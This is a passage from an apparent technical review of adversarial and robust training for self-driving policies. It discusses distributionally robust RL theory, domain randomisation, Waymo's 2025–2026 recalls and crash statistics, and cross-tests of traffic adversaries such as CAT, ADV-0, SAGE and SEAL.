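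The adversary's freedom matters too. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) compares different limits on what the adversary may do. In the loosest of the standard versions, it can choose the worst change separately for every combination of situation and action. On a road, this would be like a driver who picks a new most harmful move every tenth of a second. ADV-0 is more realistic in this respect, because its attacking car has to commit to one path.

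Defining the uncertainty set by total variation would let in events that the nominal model leaves out. A radius of 0.001, for example, would allow something entirely new to happen in one scene out of 1,000. But the policy can't learn to handle an event that never appears in its training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this the curse of support shift. An event that is possible in training but extremely unlikely is hardly any easier to learn, because the learner may need an exponential number of samples to encounter it.

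The curse goes away if the learner can use a simulator to find out what would happen in any situation. This is an advantage of simulated driving, but someone must first build the situation into the simulator.

Even then, rare outcomes take a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that, for KL sets, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the smallest probability in the nominal model. If p is 0.00001, one of its main results needs at least 1.2 million samples, multiplied by a logarithm, for every combination of situation and action. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) tightens the known limits on how many samples such methods need. Better limits reduce the number of samples needed to find the best policy for a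 given set, but they don't affect whether the set includes the conditions on real roads.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation also trains a policy in many simulated worlds, but picks them at random instead of looking for the worst. A program might draw a new value for tyre grip or wind at the start of each episode. The method has worked on physical robots, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*.

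They treat the simulator as a set of worlds with different settings and assume that one of those worlds is the real one. The policy doesn't know which, but it has a memory, so it can work out the settings from what happens and adapt. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between its real return and that of the best possible policy for the real world. With M worlds and H steps, they prove that the gap is at most of the order of

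D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

The gap grows more slowly than H, so the average loss per step shrinks as the policy keeps driving. The guarantee uses no real training data.

D is the diameter, the average number of steps the policy needs, by the best route, to get between the two situations that are farthest apart. Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume that D is limited, since a robot arm can always move back to where it was. A car can't drive back out of a serious crash, so the theory excludes the events that matter most here. Chen and colleagues also prove that, without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

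It also assumes plenty of time. With 100 worlds, and leaving out an unstated constant, the limit drops below the largest possible loss only after about 20 million steps, even if the diameter is just one step. At ten steps per second, that is around 600 hours of driving. A policy might learn how well its tyres grip in that time, but it has only a second or two to work out what a swerving driver will do.

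Random selection has another weakness that an adversary avoids. Suppose some policy loses at most two points in each of 1,000 simulated worlds. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the best average, so its average loss is at most two points. But the policy it finds could lose nothing in 999 worlds and 2,000 points in the one that matches reality. Chen and colleagues show that the limit on the gap grows as worlds similar to the real one become rarer in the random draw. An adversary would look for the world with the 2,000-point loss, however rare it is in the draw.

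Developers can make random sampling of simulator settings less wasteful by fitting it to real data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies this approach, which concentrates training on settings that are plausible given a fixed set of real recordings but keeps some randomness. With uniform sampling, the known upper bound on the gap grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so having ten times as many simulators makes the bound at least 1,000 times as large.

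Fitting the draw to data has the same problem as the traffic prior, because recordings with few dangerous moments contain little information about how those moments unfold. Fitting should work much better for tyre grip, which affects every kilometre of driving, than for drivers who run red lights.

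## What rare situations on public roads have looked like

The argument that robustness carries over depends on a generator being able to produce the dangers of real roads. Driverless taxis now offer a partial check on this. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. When Waymo recalls its software, it has to explain the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, so details of some failures are public.

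This section covers six incidents or groups of incidents from 2025 and 2026. Depending on the incident, a generator would need to produce a new path for a familiar road user, a new object or appearance, a rule or social signal, or many vehicles in trouble at once.

### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA reports that it happened during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both opened investigations. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) still listed both investigations in late November, so there is no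 fix to evaluate yet.

This is the closest of the six to what a trajectory adversary does. CAT and ADV-0 attack with vehicles, but the same method could choose a path for a pedestrian, given a good model of how pedestrians move. The simulator would also have to hide the child behind the SUV. If it gave the policy the position of every nearby road user, the scene would be much easier than the real one.

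Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes a company video in which a Waymo taxi stops in time for a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked car. In another clip, a taxi avoids a cyclist who crosses against a red light at night. Waymo chose the clips, so they don't show how often its cars succeed. Waymo also says its fleet regularly encounters pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, so situations that are rare for one driver may not be rare for a large fleet.

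### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting behind a bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

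Stopped school buses are a daily sight in American cities, so this situation was not rare in the usual sense. An update had broken the response to it. Retesting the new release on ordinary school buses might have helped, but it is not obvious that more practice with unusual scenes would have.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to address their passing of stopped school buses, but incidents continued. The NTSB is investigating two in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to its *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles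 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Most incidents came after the fix, but the rate could still have fallen a good deal. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's review opened almost a year afterward. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But the fix clearly did not stop every violation, and NHTSA is still looking for the cause of the later ones.

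A trajectory adversary might have found the original fault by making the bus creep forward or bringing another priority vehicle up behind, because the error depended on how the software interpreted other vehicles' intentions. But a policy that drove past the bus without hitting anyone would score higher under ADV-0's reward than one that waited. An adversary trained to lower that score would therefore avoid the scene that the developers needed to see.

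### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames the May incidents on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

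Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the new version by 29 June.

This fix did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

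Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy and, until then, was keeping its cars off freeways.

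A generator would need cones, signs and workers to produce these scenes, and the policy would need a penalty for entering a closed lane. A trajectory adversary could not close an open road, but it could make a recorded construction zone harder to handle, for instance by swerving at the policy's car until the gap between the cones looked like the safest way out. Waymo's first explanation, that the cars were avoiding other hazards, suggests that this would be a useful test.

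### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, mentions a passenger who escaped through the window of another Waymo that had driven into floodwater.

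Waymo immediately responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather where a fast road might flood. That protects passengers, but it does not make the driving policy better at handling water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it listed the permanent remedy as still under development.

Rearranging traffic cannot produce a flood. To include one, a simulator would have to model how deep water can stop a car or carry it away. Showing the water would not be enough, because the car had detected the water and still drove on. If the simulator didn't model these effects, a policy could drive through every simulated flood without penalty and learn to treat floods as harmless.

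### An officer's signals and a power cut

Waymo issued its other November recall after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, too recently to judge whether the fix works.

A trajectory adversary could drive a lorry between the car and the officer, but it could not produce the officer's gesture or the convention that a driver told to wait should keep waiting when the officer is out of sight.

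When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped across the city. Maxwell links to an earlier report that the cars had been seeking confirmation at intersections from people working remotely. It may be sensible for one car to stop at a dark traffic light and ask for help, but if much of a fleet does so at once, the cars can block streets. Maxwell does not report what Waymo changed afterwards.

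To find this problem in simulation, a developer would need to run many copies of the policy in one city, with a shared failure such as dead traffic lights and a limited number of remote staff to answer the cars' requests for help. CAT and ADV-0 test one car at a time. GIGAFLOW runs many copies together, but its design doesn't include the remote staff.

Emergency scenes can combine these difficulties. Officials in Austin told CNN that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Responding to CNN's investigation as a whole, Waymo said the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

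### What a trajectory adversary could have produced

| Incident | What a generator would need | Within a trajectory adversary's range? | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in Santa Monica | A new path for a known road user | Yes, if it controls pedestrians and the simulator hides the child | No fix to judge yet |
| Stopped school buses | A rule, and a penalty for breaking it | Perhaps, with a different score | No, though the rate may have fallen |
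| Closed freeway lanes | New objects and a rule | Only if the recording already has the closure | No |
| Flooded road | A new object with its own physics | No | Interim restrictions only |
| Officer directing traffic | A social signal | Only the blocked view | Too early to tell |
| San Francisco power cut | Many vehicles failing at once | No | Not reported |

The adversary could clearly produce only one of the six situations, and might produce one more with a better score. This seriously weakens the claim that adversarial traffic covers the long tail. Even a traffic prior that matched human driving perfectly would not solve the problem, because a model of how vehicles move does not include floods or hand signals.

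The approach that favours realistic scenarios has some of the same problems. World Engine could rebuild a flooded street that a fleet car had filmed, but training in that scene would not teach the policy to stop unless someone added a penalty for driving into water.

However, the table counts kinds of failure, and a different picture emerges from the injuries.

### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark for the same areas. These figures run to the end of June 2026.

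| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo says that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about three instead of 58. Under the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. For injuries of any kind, the counts are roughly 183 and 1,024, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though these intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark.

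Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so doing better than the benchmark does not establish that Waymo's cars do better than a sober, attentive driver.

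Waymo made these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check much of them. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, it publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed papers describe its methods. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer cars alone do not explain the gap.

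An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they run to mid-2026 and leave out minor collisions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

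### Injuries and violations

Waymo's breakdown of crashes by type is encouraging for training against difficult traffic. Among crashes with any reported injury, its cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 12 sideways collisions, compared with 68. Sideways collisions are probably the nearest category to a cut-in. Only two injury crashes involved a single vehicle, so nearly all the recorded injuries came from encounters with other moving road users, which are what a trajectory adversary varies.

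The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88, where the benchmark predicted 169. Needless braking, as in the invented example of the overcautious policy, might have caused some of them. The figures can't show whether it did, because they don't distinguish between cars that were hit from behind and cars that hit the one in front, or record why anyone braked.

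Most of the failures that led to recalls hardly affect the crash statistics. A car that blocks an ambulance, or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. The comparison also excludes freeways, so even a collision in a closed freeway lane would not count against Waymo. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers by these measures and still make mistakes that few competent drivers would make.

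Whether the adversary's range is wide enough depends on the goal. Varying the paths of other road users covers most of what matters for reducing injuries in ordinary city driving. A company that wants to keep its permit also has to deal with school buses, cones and police officers, and if its cars break a rule often enough, someone may eventually be injured.

### What Waymo says about simulation

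Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes how the company looks for rare events, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. That maneuver resembles the cut-ins that CAT and ADV-0 generate. Waymo considers log replay insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic. It says this makes reinforcement learning possible and exposes some of the rarest events before its cars meet them on the road.

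A separate program, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks compliance with traffic law and comfort as well as safety. This partly addresses the problem with ADV-0's score, since a critic that checks the school bus rule can flag a violation even when nobody gets hurt. The Critic evidently did not prevent the later violations, although Waymo has not said when it began using the Critic or whether the Critic caught them.

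Waymo also gives police hand signals as an example of a scene that calls for a vision-language model. So it had identified the problem by August, but it still recalled its fleet over manual traffic control in November.

The account of closed-loop simulation leaves unclear whether a learned adversary controls any of the traffic. A model of ordinary driving or a set of fixed rules could also control the reactive cars.

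### Why the record cannot settle the argument

The six incidents are not a random sample. Some came to light through video, school districts or the police, which are more likely to record a car passing a school bus than one that brakes too late for a cut-in and narrowly avoids a crash. Companies must report crashes, but near misses mostly stay private. According to Maxwell, a bill in Arizona would have required companies to report near misses, but it failed.

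Waymo's successes also skew the sample. If its cars already handle nearly every dangerous cut-in, the remaining failures will involve other things. The table would then look the same whether training against difficult traffic had worked very well or had never taken place. Measuring how much of the long tail consists of changed trajectories would require a count of the dangers the cars avoided, but Waymo releases only selected clips.

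Waymo's crash record also reflects more than its driving policy. Its cars have cameras, LiDAR, radar, detailed maps, remote assistance and a separate program that can reject a dangerous path. The company also decides where and when they drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance. Any of these factors could account for part of the low crash rate, and a fault in any of them could cause an incident.

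Waymo has published only part of its training method, so outsiders can't tell whether it trains against learned adversaries. If it does, the recalls include failures that this training didn't prevent, and if it doesn't, its low crash rate has other causes. Outsiders therefore can't attribute either the crash rate or the failures to adversarial training.

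## Whether robustness carries to other adversaries and to recorded rare events

Researchers using a simulator can train the same policy with and without an adversary and test both versions in the same scenes, which outsiders studying Waymo's record cannot do. Their experiments provide evidence about the first two steps of transfer, from one adversary to another and from generated rare events to recorded ones.

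### How a cross-test works

A cross-test compares copies of a policy that differ only in their training traffic. Each copy trains against a different adversary, except one that trains only on log replay. Every copy is then tested against every adversary in scenes it has not seen, and on the unaltered recordings.

A policy that has become a better driver should outperform the log-replay copy by about as much against adversaries it has never met as against the one it trained with. If it has merely learned that one opponent's habits, it should outperform the copy only against that opponent.

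Raw crash rates can mislead because some adversaries are harder than others. A fairer measure is the percentage by which a policy crashes less often than the log-replay copy does against the same adversary.

In the tests of both ADV-0 and SAGE, the policy first drives the recorded scene undisturbed. The generator then uses that drive to choose its attack, so the attack is tailored to the policy under test.

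### ADV-0's cross-test

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports the largest of these experiments. It compares five kinds of training traffic, each with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random seeds, for a total of 150 policies. The policies were trained on 400 Waymo scenes and tested on 100 others. The table gives crash rates averaged over the six algorithms. "Frozen" means that ADV-0 selected paths by the policy's estimated return but never trained its generator.

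| Test traffic | Trained with ADV-0 | ADV-0, frozen | CAT | Hand-written attacks | Recorded only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 28.9% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| CAT's attacks | 27.1% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| SAGE's attacks | 26.3% | 27.0% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 21.7% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% |
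| Average | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 32.0% |

The policies trained with the full ADV-0 method crashed least in every row, even against CAT and the hand-written attacks, each of which a competing policy had trained against. Compared with training on recorded traffic, ADV-0 cut crashes by 23% against its own attacks, 26% against CAT's, 22% against SAGE's and 30% against the hand-written ones. A policy that had only learned to handle ADV-0's attacks would not have improved this much against the others.

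SAGE's row matters most for comparing the methods, since none of the policies had trained against SAGE. But ADV-0, CAT and SAGE all start from the same motion predictor, DenseTNT, so a policy could benefit from having seen that predictor's typical paths. The hand-written attacks don't use a predictor and instead bend a smooth curve towards the path of the policy's car. ADV-0's gain was largest against these attacks, so familiarity with DenseTNT can't fully explain its gains.

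The results give less support to ADV-0's main innovation, the generator that keeps learning. Against SAGE, training the generator lowered the crash rate only from 27.0% to 26.3%, and the frozen generator did better with three of the six algorithms. ADV-0's advantage over CAT in that row seems to come mostly from selecting paths by the policy's return instead of by collision risk alone.

Training against an adversary that has stopped learning can be worse than training without one. In a separate comparison using only the TD3 algorithm, the generator learned the weaknesses of the untrained policy and then stayed fixed. Policies trained against it crashed in 37.8% of tests on average, compared with 34.4% after training on recorded traffic and 25.5% with the full method. This fits what Kuutti and colleagues found with their fixed adversary on the simulated motorway.

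Each average covers 30 runs, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gap between ADV-0 and recorded traffic. But all the runs use the same 100 test scenes, and the gap on log replay amounts to five of them. More seeds would not show whether another 100 scenes would give a similar result. SAGE served only as an attacker because it has its own schedule of increasing difficulty, so the table doesn't compare ADV-0 with SAGE as a training method.

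### The effect on ordinary driving

On log replay, the adversarially trained policies all crashed less on average than the policies trained on recorded traffic, so robustness doesn't always worsen ordinary driving. ADV-0's policies also completed more of the route (74% against 69%), so they didn't avoid crashes by making less progress. Training against hand-written attacks had almost no benefit in ordinary scenes, where the policies crashed slightly less but also completed slightly less of the route.

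The pattern in the averages does not hold for every algorithm. With GRPO, training on recorded traffic gave a crash rate of 18.0%, lower than CAT's 19.7% and close to ADV-0's 17.7%. With TD3, CAT had a lower crash rate than ADV-0 (16.0% against 18.7%).

Five sets of experiments have now tested CAT this way: its developers' own, those of Mei and colleagues, and those for SAGE, SEAL and ADV-0. In all five, training with CAT lowered the crash rate in ordinary recorded scenes, by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points. The experiments are not independent, because they all use Waymo's recordings and the MetaDrive simulator, and several use the same 500 scenes. Even so, they show that training against a traffic adversary does not have to make ordinary driving worse.

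These results don't show that a good policy would still drive as well in ordinary scenes after adversarial training. A policy that crashes in a fifth of ordinary scenes still has much to learn about avoiding other cars, and an adversary gives it more practice. The robot that Lechner and colleagues tested had completed all seven scenarios before they made it more robust, so its result on that test could not improve.

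*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also reports results for two planners, PlanTF and SMART, that had first learned by imitating human drivers. Training with ADV-0 cut PlanTF's crash rate from 22.0% to 19.9% on log replay and from 40.7% to 30.5% against SAGE, and SMART improved by similar amounts. But both planners strayed slightly further from the target speed of ten metres per second, which the developers attribute to more cautious driving. The comparison lacks a planner that received the same extra training without an adversary, so reinforcement learning alone may account for part of the improvement.

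### SAGE's cross-test

Nie and colleagues, who developed SAGE, ran a smaller cross-test and got a result closer to what sceptics expect. They used only TD3, with 300 training scenes and 70 test scenes.

| Test traffic | Trained with SAGE | CAT | Hand-written attacks | Recorded only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE's attacks | 31% | 37% | 33% | 44% |
| CAT's attacks | 31% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Hand-written attacks | 33% | 39% | 29% | 46% |

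In every row, the policy trained against that row's adversary crashed least. Training with CAT cut crashes by 34% against CAT's own attacks but by only 16% against each of the other two adversaries. Training with the hand-written attacks cut crashes by 36% against those attacks and by about 24% against the other adversaries. So part of what these policies learned was specific to the adversary they trained against.

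The rest carried over: in every row, each adversarially trained policy crashed less than the one trained without an adversary. Training with SAGE helped about as much against the other two adversaries as against SAGE itself, cutting crashes by 28% to 32% against all three. Against CAT's attacks, the SAGE-trained policy came second by less than one test scene. Nie and colleagues credit their gradual training schedule.

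Some of the other gains came from driving less of the route. The policy trained on hand-written attacks completed 50 to 57% of its route under attack, compared with 62 to 67% for the policy trained on recorded traffic. Training with CAT also reduced route completion, though only slightly in two of the three rows.

The two cross-tests disagree less than their averages suggest. In the TD3 runs of ADV-0's experiment, training with CAT cut crashes by 25% against CAT's own attacks and by 12 to 16% against the others, much the same pattern as in SAGE's experiment. Averaging over six algorithms makes this gap harder to see. How much robustness carries over therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the adversary, and a developer who tried only one algorithm could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

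Neither experiment trained new adversaries of a different design against the finished policies, which would be the most demanding test. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) ran a partial version of this test. It fine-tuned a policy that follows the lanes on a map, then tested it on separate scenes against the same adversary, both at its training strength and at twice that strength.

### Whether different policies share weaknesses

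Robustness to a learned adversary should carry over more easily if the scenes the adversary creates are hard for every driving policy. If the adversary only exploits one policy's odd habits, training against it teaches that policy to drop those habits, which is less useful than learning to handle generally difficult situations.

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues tested whether scenes that make one driving model fail also make others fail. They generated video of aggressive manoeuvres, such as cut-ins and tailgating, for four models that plan a path from camera images. They took the scenes in which each model failed and showed them to the other three, which failed in 45 to 85% of them.

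This suggests that the models share weaknesses, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model failed in the unfiltered scenes. That rate may have been high, because a scene contains about 39 samples on average and counts as a failure if the model's plan leads to a collision in any one of them. The test was also open-loop, meaning the models' plans didn't change what happened next.

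Policies can also fail equally often for different reasons. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, the lane-following policy and one based on the Intelligent Driver Model both failed in 51% of attacked scenes. Most of the lane-follower's failures were side impacts, because it stayed in its lane when another car cut in. If an adversary is trained only against the lane-follower, other policies trained with that adversary might therefore get much better at handling cut-ins but improve little on their own worst faults.

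### SEAL and the hard recorded scenes

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) object in *SEAL* that researchers often test a policy on attacks from the same generator used to train it. They tested their own policy against three generators, on ordinary recorded scenes and on ones chosen for being hard.

The SEAL adversary differs from CAT in two ways. First, a neural network scores each candidate path by predicting how close it will bring the two cars and how far it will push the policy from its previous course, so an attack can succeed by forcing a swerve or hard braking without a collision. Second, the attacking car follows the highest-scoring path only until shortly before the moment of greatest risk. Another network then takes over and reacts to what the policy does, using manoeuvres learned from simulated drives that ended in a collision or near miss.

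Stoler and colleagues took their hard recorded scenes from encounters that Waymo had labelled as interactive. They scored each road user's movements for safety relevance and drew 100 scenes at random from those where both scores were in the top fifth of the dataset. These scenes are harder than average, but many are probably not very rare. Replaying the human driver's path succeeded in 97% of them.

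Each cell in the table gives the share of scenes that ended in a crash, followed by the share in which the policy reached its destination. The figures are medians of four training runs. Most of the remaining scenes ended with the car leaving the road. GOOSE is another learned adversary that attacks by adjusting the control points of a curve.

| Test scenes | No adversary | Trained with GOOSE | CAT | SEAL |
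|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE's attacks | 37% / 41% | 35% / 37% | 27% / 35% | 27% / 44% |
| CAT's attacks | 46% / 32% | 47% / 25% | 32% / 32% | 32% / 42% |
| SEAL's attacks | 50% / 33% | 46% / 26% | 34% / 31% | 36% / 38% |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 21% / 48% | 23% / 44% | 15% / 50% | 15% / 59% |
| Hard recorded scenes | 38% / 28% | 42% / 19% | 38% / 24% | 29% / 38% |

Training with CAT cut crashes by about 30% against CAT's own attacks, and by similar amounts against two adversaries not used in training. In the hard recorded scenes, it made no difference to the crash rate, and the policy reached its destination slightly less often. This is the clearest evidence that robustness can carry over to other adversaries without carrying over to recorded rare events. A developer who had tested the policy only against other adversaries would have expected a large improvement in the hard scenes.

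A lower crash rate also need not mean more completed drives. Under CAT's attacks, the policy trained with CAT crashed less often than the one trained without an adversary (32% against 46%), but it left the road more often (40% against 22%), and its success rate was no different. In real driving, going off the road might be no better than hitting another car.

ADV-0's policies don't seem to show this trade-off. On log replay they averaged 0.48 safety violations per scene, while policies trained on recorded traffic averaged 0.59. Crashes fell by less than this difference, so other violations must have become less common too.

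Robustness to SEAL did carry over to the hard recorded scenes, with crashes falling from 38% to 29% and arrivals rising from 28% to 38%. Stoler and colleagues attribute this to SEAL's milder, more realistic attacks. Collisions in its scenes happened at about 3 metres per second, compared with about 4 in CAT's, and severe head-on collisions were less common. This supports the view that an attack's realism matters more than its strength. But SEAL also reacts to the policy, and its scoring covers more than collisions. The comparison with CAT and GOOSE can't separate the effects of these features from the effect of realism.

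### ADV-0 on recorded rare events

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses stricter criteria for rare events. Its developers mined 500 further segments of Waymo's recordings, none of which the policies had trained on, and picked out four groups of scenes:

- **Time to collision below 0.4 seconds.** This is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.
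- **Post-encroachment time below one second.** This is the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, and it is useful at junctions, where paths cross.
- **Hard dynamics.** Someone braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, or changed acceleration very abruptly.
- **Rare clusters.** A program sorted the road users' movements into ten clusters by curvature, speed and distance travelled, and kept scenes from the two sparsest.

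The main result is the near-miss rate, the share of drives that had no crash but in which the time to collision fell below one second or the gap fell below half a metre. The table gives the rates with reactive traffic. The scene counts are based on the assumption that the published percentages refer to the 500 segments.

| Group | Scenes (approx.) | Trained with ADV-0 | CAT | Recorded only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
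| Short time to collision | 37 | 65% | 82% | 94% |
| Short post-encroachment time | 17 | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| Hard dynamics | 16 | 55% | 85% | 85% |
| Rare clusters | 26 | 59% | 73% | 82% |
| Average of the groups | | 63% | 83% | 90% |

ADV-0 did best in every group. Training on hand-written attacks came second, with an average of 74%. The ranking was the same when the other cars replayed their recorded movements instead of reacting, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of simulated traffic.

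A lower near-miss rate doesn't necessarily mean safer driving, however, because crashes don't count as near misses. A policy could improve its score by turning near misses into crashes. With a near-miss rate of 63%, up to 37% of drives could have ended in a crash, compared with at most 10% when the rate is 90%. The results don't include crash rates for these scenes, which would show whether this happened.

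Other measures make that explanation unlikely. The shortest time to collision averaged 0.99 seconds for ADV-0, 0.83 for CAT and 0.59 for training on recorded traffic. ADV-0's policies spent 34% of the time in situations where avoiding a crash would have required braking harder than 6 metres per second squared, compared with 45% for CAT and 70% for training on recorded traffic. They also changed their acceleration less abruptly, so they probably didn't gain their margin by braking suddenly. The rare-event results don't include speed or route completion, so they can't rule out that the policies gained some of it by driving slowly.

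The near-miss rate was 63%, but the human drivers' rate would be at or near 100% in the first group of scenes. Every scene in that group qualified because the time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds in the recording, so the original drive counts as a near miss if the driver avoided a crash.

### How far the recorded scenes are from the road

The four groups favour the kinds of failure that a traffic adversary creates. ADV-0 sends a car close to the policy's car, and the first two filters pick out road users that came close to each other. This overlap may inflate the apparent benefit. The rare clusters provide a partial check because their selection doesn't depend on closeness. ADV-0 cut near misses in those clusters by 28%, not much less than the 31% in the first group.

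Even the rare clusters contain only unusual movements, so the filters could easily miss a scene with a stopped school bus or a closed lane. The simulator also discards much of each recorded scene, including any hand signal from a police officer that the original cameras filmed. MetaDrive rebuilds a recording from a map and the paths of road users, and ADV-0's policies sense their surroundings with 30 simulated laser beams.

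Training and testing also use the same dataset, Waymo's recordings. These include real dangers, but the test doesn't show whether the policies would cope with another country's roads and driving habits, or with rare events that another company recorded.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied an adversary trained on city recordings to motorways and roundabouts without retraining it. The adversary produced no physically infeasible behaviour on the motorways and little at the roundabouts, where the encounters became harder and blame was harder to assign. This is encouraging for reusing adversaries in testing, but it doesn't show that a policy's robustness would carry over in the same way.

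All of these results are limited because the policies are weak, as they were in the original CAT experiments. Even after training with ADV-0, the policies crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes, or roughly once per minute of driving, though these scenes contain more interaction than average traffic.

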